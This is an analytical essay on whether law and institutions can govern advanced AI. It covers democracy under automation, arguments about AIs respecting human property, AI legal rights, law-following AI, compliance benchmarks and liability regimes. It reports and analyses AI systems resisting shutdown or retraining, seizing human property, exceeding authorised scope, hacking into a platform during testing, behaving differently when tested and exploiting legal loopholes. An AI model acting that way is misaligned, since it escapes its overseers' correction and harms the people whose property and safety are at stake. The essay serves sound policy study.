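Stronger evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22% afterwards. The study covered only 19 doctors, and other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop.

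The evidence on whether people defer to a computer's recommendations is mixed. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. Megan Stevenson (2018) found that judges released slightly more defendants at first and then returned to their old habits. By contrast, doctors at the insurer Cigna reportedly signed off on a computer's claim denials without reading the claims. Judges have secure jobs and answer publicly for their rulings, while the doctors worked for a company that saved money when they approved denials. If that explains the difference, the damage AI does to decisions depends partly on rules and incentives.

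Hartzog and Silbey expect AI to harm institutions even under the best conditions, because staff must repair its mistakes when it is wrong and lose their skills when it is right. This argument is hard to test because either outcome would support it. In a review for Jotwell, the law professor Paul Horwitz describes a reply by Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University's law school, who asks what AI is supposed to be worse than. Someone who can't afford a lawyer often has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help. Horwitz thinks respect for institutional roles was declining well before AI, and that AI speeds up the decline. If he is right, a fall in trust after an agency adopts AI would not be enough to show that AI caused it.

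### Veitch on power beyond the law

Veitch (2025), a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, warns in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that law will lose control of AI altogether. He starts with what he calls venture legalism, in which companies use the law to secure quick profits. For example, they train models on copyrighted work and maintain that this is lawful, and a court can still decide whether they are right.

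"Algorithmic a-legality" begins when AI agents act on their own. They are not legal persons, they don't fear prison, and they can copy themselves or move across borders. Veitch therefore concludes that it makes no sense to call their conduct legal or illegal. Governments also come to depend on these systems, which they can't hold to account. He supports this with legal theory and illustrations, such as agents that control their own money on a blockchain, but doesn't measure how often AI causes harm that nobody is held responsible for.

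Nobody can punish an AI agent, but his conclusion doesn't follow from that, because a court can hold the agent's developer or the business that uses it responsible. He compares applying law to AI with reading a criminal statute to a horse, but courts have long made the owners of dangerous horses pay for the harm the horses cause.

The argument works better for software that nobody owns. Tornado Cash is a program that hides the source of cryptocurrency payments, and parts of it run on a blockchain where no one can alter them. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in 2022. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the sanctions law did not cover the unalterable parts, because nobody could own them and so they were not property. This is close to what Veitch predicts. But the law still reached one of the developers, Roman Storm, whom a jury convicted in August 2025 of conspiring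 to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Prosecutors would have more trouble with an agent whose makers were anonymous.

Veitch's view also conflicts with that of writers who fear automated dictatorship. He thinks AI will make authoritarian rulers less secure, because they can neither frighten an AI agent nor inspire its loyalty. Garfinkel's scenario requires machines that follow a ruler's orders reliably enough to replace soldiers, and the same machines can't also be too independent for anyone to control. If rulers can control their machines, a court that is still independent can hold whoever gives the orders responsible. If they can't, a dictator takes a risk by relying on an automated police force.

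### Can institutions outlast their causes?

Democracies have already lost some of the conditions that may have produced them. Britain stopped conscripting soldiers in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither country took the vote away from the men it no longer needed to conscript. American union membership fell from about a third of workers after the Second World War to around 10%, but more Americans can vote now than then.

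One reason is that taking the vote away is harder than refusing to grant it. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the elite would lose 15 by abolishing elections, on top of the risk of unrest, because plotters may go to prison and investors may leave. With a 20% chance of unrest, their total expected loss is 27, which exceeds the 20 they lose under democracy. They therefore keep democracy, although they would not have introduced it. They would abolish it only if the chance of unrest fell below about 8%.

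This is a good reason to expect democracy to survive the early stages of automation, but a weaker reason to expect it to survive the later ones. Britain and the United States stopped needing conscripts while they still needed workers and taxpayers, and full automation could remove the need for all three within a few decades. An elite can also make elections matter less without abolishing them, by funding friendly candidates or cutting a regulator's staff, and either would be far easier than a coup.

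People could protect themselves by securing rights and property before they lose their leverage. Boix suggests "universal basic capital", a fund each person receives at birth. Adults could spend the returns but not the capital, and a tax on robots could pay for the fund. He would introduce it only after AI had reduced the number of jobs. On Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, that would be too late, because people would be asking for capital just after losing the power to strike. It would be better to start it while employers still need workers.

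Starting early doesn't guarantee that the payments will last. Alaska has put part of its oil income into a public fund since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016, the governor roughly halved the dividend to help close a budget gap. The state's supreme court upheld the cut because the constitution protected the fund's capital but not the payments. Individual accounts would probably be safer because a government would have to take property from named owners, though the owners would still need courts that could stop it.

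AI might improve those courts. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used New York City data to simulate bail decisions, and estimated that an algorithm could reduce the number of defendants in jail by up to 42% with no increase in crime. Kentucky's experience suggests that real gains would be smaller, because judges may ignore the advice. Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson (2025) argue that AI can make public agencies more transparent if people remain clearly accountable and staff can check that the systems work. Hartzog and Silbey reply that organisations under pressure to save time and money will weaken these safeguards. The Cigna case supports their prediction, but it is also a reason for the law to set the safeguards rather than leave them to each organisation.

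However, whether a more capable agency does good or harm depends on who controls it. Software that finds tax evaders can also find a government's critics. Boix therefore expects AI to strengthen rulers who are already unaccountable, and countries with working constitutions and a strong civil society to prevent the worst abuses. This makes it unusually important to have sound institutions before the most capable systems arrive.

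### What would settle the disagreement

The three claims about bargaining power, damage from within and escape from the law need separate tests:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People lose political power when their labour loses value | Democracies where wages fall fastest as a share of income also weaken elections or cut support for people out of work | Voting rights and support hold up equally well in those countries |
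| AI weakens agencies and courts | Early adopters make more errors than similar bodies, and their staff get worse at working unaided | Errors and successful appeals fall, and staff keep their skills |
| AI agents escape the law | Victims repeatedly find nobody they can sue | Courts regularly find a developer, owner or user who must pay |

Researchers could begin testing the claim about agencies now, because offices often adopt software at different times. The claim about bargaining power will take longer to test. Boix reports that labour's share of American national income fell from about 64% in the postwar decades to 58%. That change is too small for researchers to learn much from it about a society that hardly needs workers. They would learn far more from a fall to 30%, but if the pessimists are right, voters would by then have much less power to act on the result.

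## Whether AI systems themselves can be governed by law

People who lose the power to strike may still own homes, land and shares. Whether they keep this property could depend on how far AI systems respect the law. In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued that AIs' respect for the law matters more than whether they share human values.

### Humans as retirees

Hanson asked his students what kind of robots they would want, and most preferred weak ones with short lives and no values of their own. He compared this to wanting immigrants to be sickly and slow-witted. He thought that while robots are about as capable as people, we should want them to be skilled and law-abiding, because such robots would make good trading partners. Once robots are far more capable, he thought, humans will be like retirees choosing a country to live in. A retiree has little work to offer, so she looks for low prices,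 people she likes, and safety from robbery, and she has much less reason to care what values the locals profess.

Hanson developed the idea in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that powerful AI with the wrong values would be a disaster. Hanson argued that every reason Chalmers gave for fearing robots also applies to foreigners. Richer newcomers might outbid us for houses with a sea view, but that problem gets worse if they share our tastes. War and theft are more serious, and he thinks societies prevent them mainly through commitments and monitoring, and only a little through shared values. He therefore wants AIs to keep the peace with humans through the same institutions they use among themselves.

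The analogy assumes that humans have savings. Hanson expects modest savings and secure property to support people's descendants, but the poorer half of American households own only about 2.5% of household wealth. He mentions that most horses could no longer earn their keep once cars arrived. Secure property rights would not have helped the horses, which owned nothing, and would not help people without savings either. Hanson's proposal therefore needs something like the capital fund that Boix suggests.

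The analogy also assumes that the locals already obey the law. A retiree can find out how a country has treated foreigners, but nobody can do that for a society of advanced AIs.

### Why AIs might leave human property alone

Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research group AI Impacts, wrote two responses that broadly support Hanson.

Grace argued that outsiders can check whether an AI follows rules more easily than whether it has good values. If an AI is much smarter than we are, we can't predict what it would do with a given set of values, so we can infer little about its values from its behaviour. People already deal with companies by checking whether they follow rules. An inspector can find out whether a firm gives its staff toilet breaks, but could hardly work out whether its policy on breaks is the best one for society. She made an exception for an AI so powerful that only its programmer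 can influence it. In that case, its values would matter most.

In her other response, Grace asked why AIs would respect human property once they could take it. She pointed out that in a large group, law works as a commitment by nearly everyone to side with the victim, so a strong robber faces a much stronger coalition. With only one AI and one human, there is no such coalition, and it seems that the AI should rob the human whenever the property is worth more than the human's future output plus the cost of stealing it.

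She gave two reasons why such a coalition might hold together even if its members felt no compassion. A plot needs a majority, and each person the plotters approach can report them. Success would also set a precedent that a majority can get away with robbing a minority, and many of the AIs that had robbed humans would then have to worry about being in the next minority.

Suppose humans own a tenth of all property, and the AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Every AI's holdings grow by 11%. Suppose also that if the legal order then breaks down, each AI loses half of what it owns. The AIs gain on average only if the chance of a breakdown is below 20%. If humans owned just 1% of all property, the chance would have to be below 2%. On this argument, humans get safer as their share shrinks, because AIs have less to gain by taking their property.

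### Could AIs exclude humans safely?

The conclusion of that example depends on the chance of a breakdown. If AIs could rob humans without alarming each other, even a 1% share would be worth taking. Grace warned that an obvious line between humans and AIs would make it easier to treat humans as a special case, so a plotter could expect others to join and the AIs would have little reason to fear being next.

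History suggests that she was right to worry. In Acemoglu's examples of Barbados and South Africa, colonists respected one another's property while they enslaved Black people or took their land. In both cases the line was race, everyone could see which side they were on, and the legal order among the owners lasted for generations. The line between a human and a data centre is at least as clear, so these examples are a serious problem for the argument from precedent.

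The reason that workers protect pensioners doesn't carry over either, because workers expect to grow old but no AI expects to become human.

Grace proposed blurring the line between humans and AIs by having many kinds of AI, people who are partly machine, and a single legal system for all of them. Shared ownership might help more. If humans and AIs held shares in the same companies, and AIs had made loans secured by human-owned land, seizing human property would also damage a lot of AI property. This would make seizure more complicated and expensive, but a capable group of AIs could probably untangle the claims if they had enough to gain.

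AIs might not need to break the law to take human property. If they could vote or influence legislators, they could tax it. A yearly tax of 5% would take more than half of it in 14 years. Grace counted a law that permits robbing a minority as a breach of the legal order, which is sensible for her purposes, but a court might disagree.

### Rights that give AIs something to lose

Under current law, an AI can't own anything or sue anyone, so AIs are outside the legal order that Hanson and Grace assume they already belong to. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that this exclusion makes conflict between humans and AIs more likely. They consider AIs that can plan over long periods and have goals humans don't share. Humans would want to switch such AIs off or retrain them, and the AIs would have reason to prevent it.

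The payoffs below are invented, but the game has the same structure as theirs. Each cell gives the humans' payoff first and the AI's second.

| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans leave the AI alone | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3 if the other does not attack, 1 instead of 0 if it does). Both therefore attack and get 1, although both would have preferred 3.

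Salib and Goldstein think a peace treaty between humans and AIs wouldn't prevent an attack, because after a successful one nobody would be left to punish the winner. They also think that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would make little difference. They propose giving AIs the basic private rights that companies have: to make contracts, own property and sue over injuries. With these rights, an AI could do a small job for pay, and a court could enforce the deal. The AI would need property rights because its pay would be worthless if humans could take it back at any time.

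Many small deals can add up to a large benefit that a war would destroy. Suppose trade raises the payoff from peace to 6 for each side, while a successful attack still brings 5. As in the example of Anthropic and its rival, each side then does best by keeping the peace if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If trade raised the payoff to 9, the threshold would fall to 20%.

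The main weakness is that AIs may stop needing humans if computing power becomes plentiful. While it is scarce, economists' usual argument for trade applies, since even someone who is better at everything has limited time and gains by trading. An AI that earns $1,000 an hour from research should hire a $20-an-hour bookkeeper instead of doing the accounts itself. But if running another copy of the AI costs $2 an hour, the copy will do the bookkeeping. If trade with humans then raised the AI's payoff from peace only to 4, attacking would again be its best choice whatever humans did.

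Trade is also an imperfect protection between countries. Britain was Germany's largest export market in 1913, and they were at war a year later.

Rights could also help AIs become powerful enough to attack later. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) warns that AIs with broad legal rights could do what some corporations have done and use their legal status to shape the law for anti-social ends. An AI that expects to grow stronger has good reason to trade peacefully until it can win. Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, humans would have to watch how much AIs own as well as whether they keep their contracts.

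*Against Coercion* (2026) would go further and give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and of the computing power it needs. It argues that a superintelligence would honor such a contract partly because it would also protect the superintelligence from other AIs, which is close to Grace's point. But if nobody may take an AI's computing power, it is hard to see how anyone could shut it down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) tries to resolve this by treating a shutdown as a conflict between rights, like the conflicts between human rights that courts already settle. A dangerous AI could do a lot of damage while a court considered whether to stop it, but this approach could work if officials may act first and a hearing follows, as happens when police arrest a suspect.

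### Training agents to obey

The proposals so far rely on an AI gaining by obeying the law. Other writers want developers to build obedience in. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors worry about "AI henchmen", agents that carry out any order from the person they serve. A criminal's accountant may refuse to forge documents, or may testify later, but an agent trained only to please its user would do neither. O'Keefe and his co-authors propose that agents refuse to break important laws even when told to. They would have the law place duties directly on AI agents without necessarily giving them rights. They think such agents are needed most in government. If automated forces replace soldiers, these agents could refuse unlawful orders, as Soviet special forces did in 1991.

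In a survey of this field, which they call legal alignment, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, describe three uses of law:

- Its content can tell an AI what not to do, such as commit fraud.
- Its methods of interpretation can help an AI apply vague instructions. An agent told to "respect privacy" could look at similar past cases and ask what the instruction was for.
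- Its structures can serve as models. Agency law, which covers people who act for others, says when an agent should go back and ask for clarification.

They argue that law is a better source of rules than a document written inside a company, because legislatures make it in public and courts have tested it on real disputes. Law is also updated without the developer having to do anything. They regard legal compliance as a minimum standard, since plenty of harmful conduct is legal.

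In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) says that earlier writers treated law as an umpire and that it could also be a coach. Suppose you ask ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for a date that turns out to be the day of the Indianapolis 500. The best available room costs $1,000, and an equally good one in the next town is much cheaper. Boeglin divides the problem into four parts. ChatGPT needs authority to book anything. It must serve you, even if another hotel would pay OpenAI a higher commission. It must work out what you meant, for instance from your past bookings and common commercial practice. And it must not hack the hotel's booking system to get you a discount.

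Law is clearest on the commission and the hacking. ChatGPT can't learn from the law whether the user came for the race, so it would be sensible for it to ask. It may be reasonable for the law to settle what is forbidden and whose interests count, and for the user to supply the rest.

Legal alignment differs from Hanson's approach in why an AI system would obey the law. Kolt distinguishes two theories of why people obey. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought law should make sense to a "bad man" who cares only about the consequences for himself. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that people in a healthy legal system take an "internal point of view", using the rules as standards for judging their own and other people's conduct. Hanson, Grace, and Salib and Goldstein all offer reasons that would persuade Holmes's bad man, while legal alignment tries to produce AI systems with something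 closer to Hart's internal point of view.

A willingness to obey the law when nobody is watching is itself a value, so developers who want AI systems to have it must still solve a smaller version of the problem that Hanson hoped law would let them avoid. They need to instil one value instead of all of them, and Grace's argument suggests that others can check it more easily.

### Which law, and what if it is vague or unjust?

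An AI agent could follow the law of the place where it acts, or where its servers, its developer, its user or the people it affects are located. Suppose someone in Virginia asks an assistant to record a phone call with a customer in California. Virginia requires the consent of one person on the call, but California generally requires everyone's. Here the assistant could follow the stricter rule with little difficulty. That approach wouldn't work if one country ordered a company to hand over data and another forbade it. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving agents location data and up-to-date legal databases, but they recognise that someone must first decide who chooses the jurisdiction.

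Vague law is less of an obstacle to governing AI than it may seem, since people follow standards such as "reasonable care" most of the time. Company rules for AI are at least as vague, and no courts clarify them. A bigger problem is that an AI agent may comply with the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. Kolt cites the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI the world's financial data and laws, with the goal of "maximum profit legally". Schneier expects it to find loopholes, some too complicated for people to notice.

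Complete obedience to the law can also be harmful. A self-driving car that never broke the speed limit would take longer to get a dying person to hospital. Legislators wrote many laws expecting officials to enforce them only some of the time, and many legal systems excuse people who break a rule to prevent something worse.

Kolt and colleagues say a well-designed AI would clearly not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery. They find other cases harder, such as a tax that mostly hurts a minority too weak to challenge it. An AI that picks which laws to follow could undermine the rule of law, while one that obeys every law could help an oppressive government. They mention international human rights law as a possible fallback.

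Distinguishing between refusing and resisting would settle many of these cases. If an AI may always decline to act, it can avoid helping with a wicked but legal plan without breaking any law. A conflict arises only if the law *requires* the act, for instance if a government orders all AI assistants to report its critics. Even then, an AI that declines to report people is much less dangerous than one that sabotages the police. Developers could therefore allow AIs to disobey the law by refusing in extreme cases, but rule out active resistance. The drawback is that an AI would stand by in some situations where we would admire a person for doing more.

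Responsibility for harm stays with people for now. Kolt and colleagues stress that designing an AI to comply with the law doesn't absolve its developer or user. Criminal law would need adapting before it could apply to the AI itself, because most crimes require a guilty mind. California and New York avoid the question of whether an AI can have one by referring in their AI safety laws to conduct that would be a crime, such as murder or theft, if a human had engaged in it.

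### How well do current models comply?

Two tests from 2025 and 2026 gave AI agents ordinary work that they could do either lawfully or unlawfully.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models in simulated organisations in the European Union. The researchers wrote 60 harmless requests covering data protection, scientific misconduct, copyright, competition, discrimination and consumer protection, then expanded them to 600 with variations. A model responded by calling software tools, and the researchers compared the settings it chose with a list based on EU legislation. They ran each request ten times and counted a run as unlawful if any setting broke the law.

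| Model | Lawful runs | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.3% | 46.1–64.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.7% | 44.5–60.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 40.2–58.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 45.4% | 37.4–53.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 45.1% | 36.2–54.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 40.6% | 32.3–49.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 38.1% | 29.0–47.3% |

These results are poor, since a coin flip on a single yes-or-no setting would be lawful half the time. The ranking means little because even the intervals for the best and worst models overlap slightly. (The paper's text puts the gap between them at 27.4 points, but its figures give 17.2.) The three Qwen models show no sign that larger models comply more.

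The researchers also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the relevant articles of EU law and told it to comply, which made hardly any difference. This suggests that the model's problem was not simply ignorance of the rules. But this result comes from only one model, and the estimate is imprecise.

The test may also make the models look worse than they were. The researchers discarded any run in which a model didn't use the necessary tool, so a model that stayed within the law by declining to act got no credit. In the worst category, only about 30% of runs counted.

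A newer test, *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026), compares agents with people. It had 11 models choose pictures for a commercial website, for merchandise such as T-shirts, and for a presentation to investors. The models chose from 100 public-domain photographs from the US National Park Service and 100 similar ones from a commercial picture library. Every task could be completed lawfully, but the images had no watermarks, so an agent had to open the file information to see which were under copyright. An agent that never looked would pick a copyrighted picture about half the time.

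Each task came in four versions. One didn't mention copyright, one asked the agent to respect it, one said the job was urgent, and one said it was urgent and that the agent shouldn't worry about licences.

Agents chose copyrighted pictures even though free ones were available. When nobody mentioned copyright, they did so about as often as the human participants, who had no legal training. Carelessness could explain that result for both groups. An instruction to respect copyright reduced violations, but agents were then substantially more likely than humans to use copyrighted pictures. This second result is more worrying because the agents had a direct instruction and a simple way to follow it.

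The version in which the user dismisses the law is the most relevant to law-following AI. In this version, violations rose among the open-weights models (which anyone can download and run), and the results for proprietary models were sharply different. Something about how companies build proprietary models seems to make them less likely to break the law for a user. It would be useful to know whether this comes from training on legal compliance or from general caution.

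Both tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But neither test involved a large reward for breaking the law, or an agent that could hide what it did.

### Obedience as an engineering problem

A legislature can order companies to build agents that obey the law, but the order has little effect if engineers don't know how. In other areas, officials can make up for weak compliance with inspections and fines. Those still work on developers, but Kolt doubts they would work on the agents themselves. Possible sanctions include confiscating an agent's assets, banning it from certain activities, or modifying or deleting it. Developers may not want to build in penalties that cost them money, a very capable agent may be impossible to switch off, and nobody knows whether the threat would deter it. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would help a little, because agents that could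 own property could pay fines.

A recent decision by OpenAI suggests that engineers still have far to go. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of September 28 that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

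Staying within an authorised scope should be easier for an AI agent than obeying the law. A scope covers one job and is set by the people the agent works for, who can write it in plain words, whereas the law fills thousands of volumes, varies by place and often depends on the facts. If a leading developer can't yet make its newest model reliably stay within its authorised scope, it is unlikely to be able to guarantee that the model will obey the law. Exceeding that scope isn't always illegal, however. An agent that edits the wrong file has usually broken no law, though one that enters someone else's computer without permission probably has.

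Boeglin sees reason for hope in the large body of statutes and court decisions that models can learn from. Yet a model can know a rule without following it, as the experiment with the text of EU law suggests. Companies also haven't made legality an absolute requirement. OpenAI tells its models in its published rules to comply with applicable law. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, according to Kolt, doesn't include legal compliance among its "hard constraints", the few things Claude must never do. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has said that regulators could in principle require every such document to begin with a section that takes precedence over the rest, and Kolt thinks law could be that section.

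There is a case for holding AI systems to this standard even though people break the law too. In the copyright test, the human participants did about as badly as the agents when nobody mentioned copyright. But copies of a model share its faults, so a weakness that appears in one office will probably appear in all of them, unlike the dishonesty of a single clerk.

The OpenAI case shows that testing can catch a problem before release, but passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. If a model breaks no law in 1,000 trials, its true rate of violations could be as high as 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% interval). At a million tasks a day, that would be 3,000 violations. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as it did in the test. Kolt points out that current agents often recognise when they are being tested and act differently, and that more capable ones might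 avoid obvious violations while committing others that humans can't detect. The advantage Grace sees in rules over values would then shrink, because rules are easier to check only when people can see what the AI has done.

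## What the argument implies for AI governance proposals

Developers can't yet guarantee that an AI system will obey the law, so legislators also have to decide what to require of the people who build it, use it or might be harmed by it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts such measures by where they interrupt the path to harm. The path has five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it becomes available to users (diffusion), someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, that use leads to an initial harm, and the initial harm has a wider impact.

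Measures aimed at the first two steps are capability-modifying interventions, because they change which capabilities exist or who can get them. Adaptation takes the available capabilities as given and comes in three kinds:

- Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, so that less of it happens.
- Defence reduces the initial harm when someone does use AI harmfully.
- Remedy reduces the wider impact after the initial harm.

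Bernardi and colleagues count criminal penalties as avoidance, even though courts impose them after the crime, because the threat of punishment deters people beforehand.

### An attack on a power grid

One of the paper's examples is a small terrorist group that uses AI to attack infrastructure. The table applies the five steps to an electricity grid.

| Step | What happens | A legal measure | A technical measure |
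| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Development | A company trains a model that can find flaws in grid software | Make the company liable for some of the damage | Train the model to refuse such requests |
| Diffusion | The group gets access to the model | Require sellers to check who their customers are | Keep the model on the company's servers, behind filters |
| Use | The group tries to break in | Agree with other countries to prosecute attackers | Detect intruders while they are still exploring the network |
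| Initial harm | Substations switch off | Require the grid operator to fix known flaws quickly | Use AI to find and repair flaws first |
| Impact | Hospitals lose power | Require hospitals to have backup power and compensate victims | Build generators and switches that staff can work by hand |

Every step has both a legal and a technical measure, so the choice between law and technology is different from the choice between restricting AI and adapting to it. A statute banning a training run and a statute requiring backup generators are both laws, but only the first restricts AI.

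Whether a measure counts as restriction or adaptation depends partly on definitions. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) classifies controls on the chemicals needed to make a toxin as restrictions on capabilities. Bernardi and colleagues would call the same controls avoidance, because the controls do not restrict the AI itself.

Remedies can be simple. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating the switches by hand. A fully automated grid might have stayed off longer.

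The measures also affect each other's value. Suppose attackers make ten attempts a year, two succeed, and each success costs $500 million, for a total of $1 billion. Backup power that halves the cost of a success saves $500 million a year on its own. If other measures have already cut attempts by 30% and halved the success rate, backup power saves only $175 million. All three reductions together lower the yearly loss to $175 million, but a new model that quadrupled the number of attempts would raise it to $700 million. Good adaptation therefore makes restrictions less urgent, but they are still useful.

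Anderljung and Hazell support restricting AI capabilities when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and a targeted restriction is available. Targeting matters because a crude filter may stop more legitimate users than criminals. For example, a model that refuses to discuss software flaws can't help a power grid's engineers fix them.

The main proposals for governing AI act at different steps and need different things from the law:

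| Programme | Where it mainly acts | What it needs from the law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treating AI as a normal technology | Use, initial harm and impact | Regulators that can adjust over years or decades |
| Developer liability and insurance | Development and diffusion | Courts that can trace harm to a developer and make it pay |
| Slowing development | Development | Rules that bind every serious competitor |
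| Protective technology | Use and initial harm | Duties or subsidies that get people to adopt it |

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings around them, about 40 years after the first power stations opened. Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which would give regulators time to learn.

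In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most defences against misuse should act after someone has used the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can detect a link to a fake bank. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few organisations, because this would concentrate power and leave society exposed if a single safeguard failed. They prefer resilience, in which they include incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and competition between developers.

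This programme depends on law more than it may appear to. Adoption is slow partly because rules require, for example, a physician to interpret a mammogram and two pilots to fly an airliner. If legislators repealed such rules to save money, the forecast of slow diffusion would become less reliable.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Two months later, they published a joint statement with some *AI 2027* authors, whose scenario describes explosively fast AI progress. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong artificial general intelligence arrived, and that such a system would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. They still disagreed about how likely that was, but agreed on transparency, auditing and reporting.

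The Danish survey described earlier, which found no detectable effect of chatbots on hours or earnings by the end of 2024, fits the forecast of slow change. The forecast is harder to reconcile with a July 2026 incident in which agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking ability. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the test used a model that OpenAI had not released. Because the harm came directly from development, slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not have prevented it.

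Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was a familiar security failure, and that companies can fix it by isolating their tests properly. That seems right for this incident. But the failure happened during testing, so adaptation measures aimed only at AI products on the market start too late.

### Making developers pay

Developer liability can affect what happens inside the company, because a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them before release. The main limit, as in the earlier example of a firm with $10 billion in assets, is that a firm can't pay more in damages than it owns. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a partial answer in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under his proposal, courts would charge developers for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it, while the company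 can still pay.

For example, suppose an AI agent causes $100 million of damage, and a court finds that there was a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster instead. The developer would pay $100 million in compensation, plus $1 billion in punitive damages for the expected cost of that disaster. American courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, so judges or legislators would have to change that rule. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and here they would be exactly ten times.

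A jury would also find it very hard to estimate the risk, and the extra payment depends on that estimate. If the chance was one in 10,000, the payment falls to $100 million. And the proposal does nothing about a catastrophe that comes without a smaller accident first. It is still better than ordinary liability for large risks, because it would give developers a reason to take near misses seriously even when the actual damage was small.

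Compulsory insurance could make more money available to compensate victims. Under the Price-Anderson Act, operators of American nuclear plants must carry insurance, and all of them contribute if an accident at one plant exceeds its operator's policy. This makes about $16 billion available and gives each operator a reason to care about safety at the other plants. AI developers could form a similar pool. But the Act limits the nuclear industry's liability in return for the insurance, and a cap for AI companies would weaken the incentive to prevent harm that liability is supposed to provide. Private insurers may also be reluctant to cover AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes claims arising from generative AI.

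Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027.

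### The White House accord and New York's RAISE Act

On September 29, 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and let an independent board committee review the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism.

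The companies have since agreed to some dates. After a December 3 meeting, the White House said the companies would hire an external auditor by the end of the month and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The board committees will "aim" to meet by the same date.

Voluntary promises can have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that announces an audit and doesn't carry it out might face a case. Baker Botts reports that the commission is investigating several AI companies over possibly unfair or deceptive practices. But a company could avoid such a case by promising very little, and the accord lets the companies decide what the standards contain.

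New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a binding law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that it covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and requires them to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register with the state and publish a safety framework.

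Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to New York State, compared with 15 days in California. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This duty matters after the Hugging Face incident because it covers systems that no customer has seen.

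New York's AI safety law mainly produces information, which is the first thing adaptation requires. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking whether it worked. A grid operator can't respond to a new kind of attack it hasn't heard about. Yet Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed report could help attackers. But the state would do more for defenders if it quickly passed on the parts they need.

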